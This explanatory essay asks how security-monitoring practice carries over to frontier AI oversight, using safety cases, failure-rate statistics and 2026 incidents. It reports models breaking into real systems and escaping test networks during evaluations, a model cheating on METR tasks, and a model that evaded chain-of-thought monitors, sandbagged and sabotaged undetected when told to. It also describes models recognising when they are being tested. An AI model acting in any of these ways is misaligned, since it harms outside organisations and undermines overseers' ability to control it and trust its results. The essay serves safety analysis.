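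Security posture tools seldom make this connection explicitly, so a person has to notice when an intended state has become too weak. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as more criminals using AI, which would increase the number of attempts in the formula. Developers would repeat the tests during training, at set intervals and after set increases in computing power, and monitor both kinds of indicator after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses these indicators to judge companies' policies, adds that thresholds need a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

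The weak point is the expert estimates. Campos and colleagues would ask experts, for example, which hacking tasks a model must master before it raises the chance of a successful attack on a large company by ten percentage points. They accept that it is still hard to link test scores to real harm. If the experts in the example had put the chance of success at 2% instead of 20%, the safeguards would be allowed to let through one attempt in eight. At 50%, they would be allowed to let through only one in 200. A developer that picks its own experts therefore has a lot of room to get estimates that its existing safeguards already satisfy.

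Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerable risk through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until then, they want developers to publish their own figure. This would at least let outsiders object to it, which is hard when a company's tolerance is implicit in its choice of safeguards.

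### Safety cases that need maintenance

A safety case, or assurance case, is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose one for the US Defense Department, where several of them work. Their process has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The developer has to plan the maintenance phase in advance, because a declaration of assurance remains valid only while somebody keeps testing the system, either at set intervals or after certain events.

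A single argument can also expose gaps between specialists' work. In one of their examples, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team tests its software for ordinary flaws. Neither considers that someone could make the robot move dangerously by placing a specially designed pattern in front of its camera. A safety case that had to support the claim "the robot will not injure people nearby" would give both teams a reason to ask who had checked the camera.

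Live data could keep parts of such an argument current. Suppose the invoice company's safety case relies on a filter that catches 95% of prompt injections, and staff test it every week with new examples. If the rate falls to 85%, software can flag that step in the argument and every conclusion that depends on it. Trustworthy AI Posture does much the same with its tree, but in a written case the company also has to explain why 95% is enough and why the tests resemble real attacks, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the number.

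The data cannot reveal a step that is missing from the argument. If engineers let the agent open email attachments, an attacker could hide instructions in one. The weekly tests might still show 95%, because they cover only requests that customers type. The company would have to review the case when it added the feature, so the engineers would have to tell whoever maintains the case about the change.

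## Which parts of the security model work for AI systems

Security monitoring starts with an inventory, which for AI systems is a list of what each model can do and reach. Engineers are more likely to report a change in a model's abilities or access if somebody keeps this list. Monitoring also needs an intended state, telemetry, thresholds, someone with the authority to stop a system, and an independent check. All six transfer fairly well to the infrastructure around an AI model, such as its network and permissions, but much less well to the model's behaviour.

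### An inventory of models and their uses

An AI company can list its models, the machines they run on, the tools they can use and the outside firms that test them. Gaps in the list cause the same problems as unregistered servers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. As with incomplete scan coverage in security, staff could not tell from the monitored runs what was happening in the others.

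A model can also affect systems it no longer runs on. Developers use models to write training examples for other models and to grade their answers, so a fault can pass from one model to another. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions.

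A company that cancels a product may still build on the underlying model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company still hoped to train later models from the same base. Further training may correct the faults, but an inventory of released products would not show that those later models shared a base with the cancelled one.

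### Checking the network around a model

On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, in an environment supplied by an outside testing firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither firm noticed until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either.

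Several fairly simple checks could have caught the problem:

- Before each test, a program on every test machine tries to reach a harmless outside address, and the test starts only if the attempt fails.
- A program compares the network's actual rules, including those at the testing firm, with a written rule that forbids outside connections.
- An alarm goes off when the network logs show traffic leaving the closed network.
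- Someone compares the names of the fictional companies with real internet addresses. In one incident, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website.

Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped. The comparison with a written rule is the least certain of the four. If Irregular believed that the machines were allowed online, its own rule might have permitted the connection, and the check would have passed. The two firms needed to agree on a single intended state.

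Security methods suit infrastructure mainly because a bad setting is visible before it causes harm. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. An assessor who read the transcripts of 3,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 12% chance of seeing even one of the six. But a connection test on any affected machine would have exposed the fault before a model did anything wrong.

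Two incidents at OpenAI show how far such checks can go.

| Incident in 2026 | What let the models out | Could a configuration check have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Test machines had internet access that nobody had noticed | Yes, by testing the connection |
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Models exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Probably not, because every setting could have been correct |
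| OpenAI, 20 September | A gap in the network settings | Yes, if the check covered that setting |

A program can find a gap only if someone has thought to check for it. In the July incident, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The September incident came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its network controls.

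OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out. This is a form of penetration testing, and it can find gaps that the configuration checks do not cover. But a failed escape is evidence only about the models that tried, and the next model may be better at escaping.

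### The rate of a behaviour

Trustworthy AI Posture (Lupo et al.) converts all evidence into successes and failures. One success may be enough for a setting, such as whether a storage folder is public or private, because a program that reads it twice will normally get the same answer. For a behaviour, the developer has to estimate a rate, since a language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth.

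Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. The same action was correct inside Anthropic's closed network but a break-in outside it, so a program checking the model's commands against a list of permitted ones could not have distinguished the two cases without knowing where the commands went.

Suppose testers agree on a definition, run a model *n* times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is:

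(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit for *p* at 95% confidence. The limit is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 runs, the limit is about 0.1%, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
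| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A perfect record in 3,000 runs may be reassuring for a tool that drafts office memos, but it is not nearly enough for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Even these limits assume that the runs are independent. If testers ran 30 different tasks 100 times each, and the model got the same result every time it repeated a task, they would have only 30 independent results and the upper limit would be about 10%. Failures tend to cluster. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found came from the same scenario and reached the same organisation.

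The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had not captured. The company suspended access and wrote new tests. Attackers widen the gap between test results and real use because they do not choose their requests at random. Someone who finds the one wording in 10,000 that gets past a safeguard can keep using it.

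Rates of misbehaviour are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could repeat that comparison for every new version, much as an administrator repeats a security scan.

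### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a server being scanned, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. When METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Sol in June, the model reasoned about its test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. This does not prove that Sol behaved differently as a result, but the possibility weakens any test result.

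Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the runs give no upper limit. OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level that blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would help, but the count would be too low if a model recognised tests without revealing it.

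Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. One of Anthropic's models correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. Another recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic points out that three incidents are too few to show that newer models handle this better.

Testers know about this reasoning because many models write out their thoughts before acting. This text, called the chain of thought, gives AI companies a kind of telemetry that security teams never had, as if a server logged its reasons for changing a setting. A model's monitorability is how well others can detect its misbehaviour from such evidence.

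OpenAI reported in September that monitorability had fallen from Sol to Astra. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers asked for evasion, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. *Astra is hard to monitor*, one writer's critical post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer do the job OpenAI relies on it for.

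The fall in monitorability makes the halving of Astra's flags harder to interpret. The number of flags, like a count of vulnerabilities, depends partly on how much is detected. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80%, it would raise 80 flags. 40 flags for Astra could then mean 50 bad actions at the same catch rate, or 100 at a catch rate of 40%. Such a steep drop in the catch rate seems unlikely, partly because OpenAI's monitors also examine a model's actions, which are harder to hide than its thoughts. But the overview doesn't include a catch rate for the simulation, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

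METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in security findings is usually good news if coverage has stayed the same, but a fall in detected AI misbehavior may be a reason to test the monitor.

Developers can partly protect this evidence. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders during training, since the model could otherwise learn to write whatever earns a good grade. The company also runs detectors on the model's internal activity, so this check does not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

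### Thresholds that depend on a disputed measure

METR estimates a model's ability from its "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR works this out by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in this way. Sol's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

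| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and anything above 270 hours is well beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. If a law required stronger safeguards at 50 hours, the developer could have been above or below that threshold. METR instead used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models.

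The State Department had a similar problem when new scoring rules changed its sites' grades, but an administrator could still look up each missing patch. The disagreement over Sol is more fundamental, because a model that cheats successfully may show considerable skill without giving any evidence that it can do the task honestly.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each one, according to the Greek business publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's leaders favour measuring capability by combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and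 misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

The proposal for the first threshold is better. OpenAI wants it to focus on monitorability, having found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A company whose telemetry had become unreliable would then have to fix it before building a more capable model. FedRAMP's rule on failed checks follows much the same principle.

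### What could stand in for exploitation data

Security teams can check whether a ranking method works because attackers exploit thousands of vulnerabilities in a month, as FIRST's test showed. For AI, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, reports about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, the company with the most known cases, which is too few to train a statistical model of much use.

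Public incident records are one possible substitute. The OECD runs an AI incident monitor that includes Anthropic's case. Its entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), uses an AI-generated summary and carries a warning that the information does not represent the organisation's official views. More importantly, the monitor can list only incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, so a rise in the count may only mean that more companies have looked.

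Near misses would provide more data if companies also published how many runs they had examined. A count of three incidents means little by itself, but a rate of six harmful runs out of 141,006 can be compared with next year's figure or another company's. Such comparisons would still need care, because a company that tests hacking will see more break-ins than one that tests translation.

Developers can also test new safeguards on past failures. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from its internal use in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This shows that the company learned from those failures, but engineers had designed the safeguards with them in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

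FIRST's test of EPSS was stricter because it used only attacks that occurred after the scores were produced. A developer could similarly rank its uses of a model by expected risk, keep the ranking fixed, and compare it with the incidents of the next six months. It would have to examine some low-ranked uses as closely as the high-ranked ones, or it would find incidents mainly in the uses it had ranked as risky.

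These substitutes provide little information about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Small incidents help to predict large ones only if they share causes. METR was still somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice more dangerous tendencies too. That inference becomes weaker as models get better at concealment.

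### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI used authority like that of a federal authorizing official several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the incident on 20 September.

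The same report describes a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the order itself could take about an hour. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the run unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the harmful activity was exposed to the public for roughly an hour and affected 15 outside systems, so even a response that met these targets might have come too late to prevent most of the damage.

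OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposed procedure is stricter than a federal authorization in some ways. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would write a dissenting report and that the training team would have to answer it. Several senior managers would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The company would also need a plan for stopping all affected runs if a new problem undermined the safety case. This requirement resembles the lapsing certificates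 that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use by staff or customers. This limit matters because *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which the system is deployed. An argument that relies on the training network being closed does not show that the model is safe once it can send email.

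Every manager with a veto would also work for the company that wants to release the model. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The New York Times reported that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates, and added no new security measures. A spokesman said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously. The employees were anonymous, but the reporters had seen the messages.

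Both training pauses followed an incident, so they show that OpenAI will stop after something has gone wrong. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a threshold can work in advance, because OpenAI acted on poor test results before customers had the model. But the decision may have been fairly easy, since the model's predecessor had come out less than a month earlier and a less honest successor would have been a worse product.

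CISA can make a federal agency meet a deadline that the agency dislikes. OpenAI has asked for this kind of outside authority. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on the company's behalf, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI has complained that its pause was costly and that it did not know whether others applied similar standards, so it would benefit from rules that also bound its rivals. This commercial interest also supports the case for regulation, because a voluntary pause is most costly for the company that pauses first.

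### What an outsider can verify

An independent assessor can test a network without trusting the company. If the company claims its training machines are offline, the assessor can try to connect from them. For model behaviour, however, METR says that testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a monitoring system. Finding that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

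METR also discloses limits on its independence. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on private information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

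FedRAMP's assessors also depend on the companies that hire them, but they follow published rules and don't make the final decision. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, including a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. They would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. An auditor of Sol with that freedom could have decided how to score cheating before seeing which method suited the developer.

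Outside testers also belong in the inventory. The faulty connection was in the test environment of Irregular, a separate firm hired partly for an independent view. Anthropic plans to check its suppliers more closely and was discussing a METR review of the three incidents.

### The best case on each side

The best argument for applying the security model to AI is that good containment reduces the need to predict behaviour. If a model cannot reach the internet, it cannot attack an outside company over it, whatever its failure rate. Layers of protection also help. If isolation, monitoring and the model's own training each miss 5% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous action in 8,000 (0.05³ = 0.000125). Security engineers have built defences like this for decades against human attackers, whose behaviour they could not predict either.

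The best argument against layered defence is that the layers may fail for the same reason. A more capable model may be better at escaping isolation, evading monitors and hiding what it failed to learn in training. If each layer then fails 20% of the time rather than 5%, all three fail together once in 125 times, or 64 times as often. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a monitoring model shares a blind spot with the model it monitors, it adds less protection than it seems to.

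Containment is also weakest where a model is most useful. OpenAI's employees can give internal models access to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code. When they do, the company relies more on the models' training and on monitoring. A customer who buys an assistant to answer email cannot keep it on a closed network.

A company that uses an AI agent can turn some claims about the agent's behaviour into settings. For example, it may want an invoice agent to show customers only their own invoices. If the database lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's records, the agent cannot retrieve another customer's invoice even if someone tricks it, and a program can check that permission every hour. The company would still have to measure how often the agent states the wrong amount or promises a refund that nobody approved.
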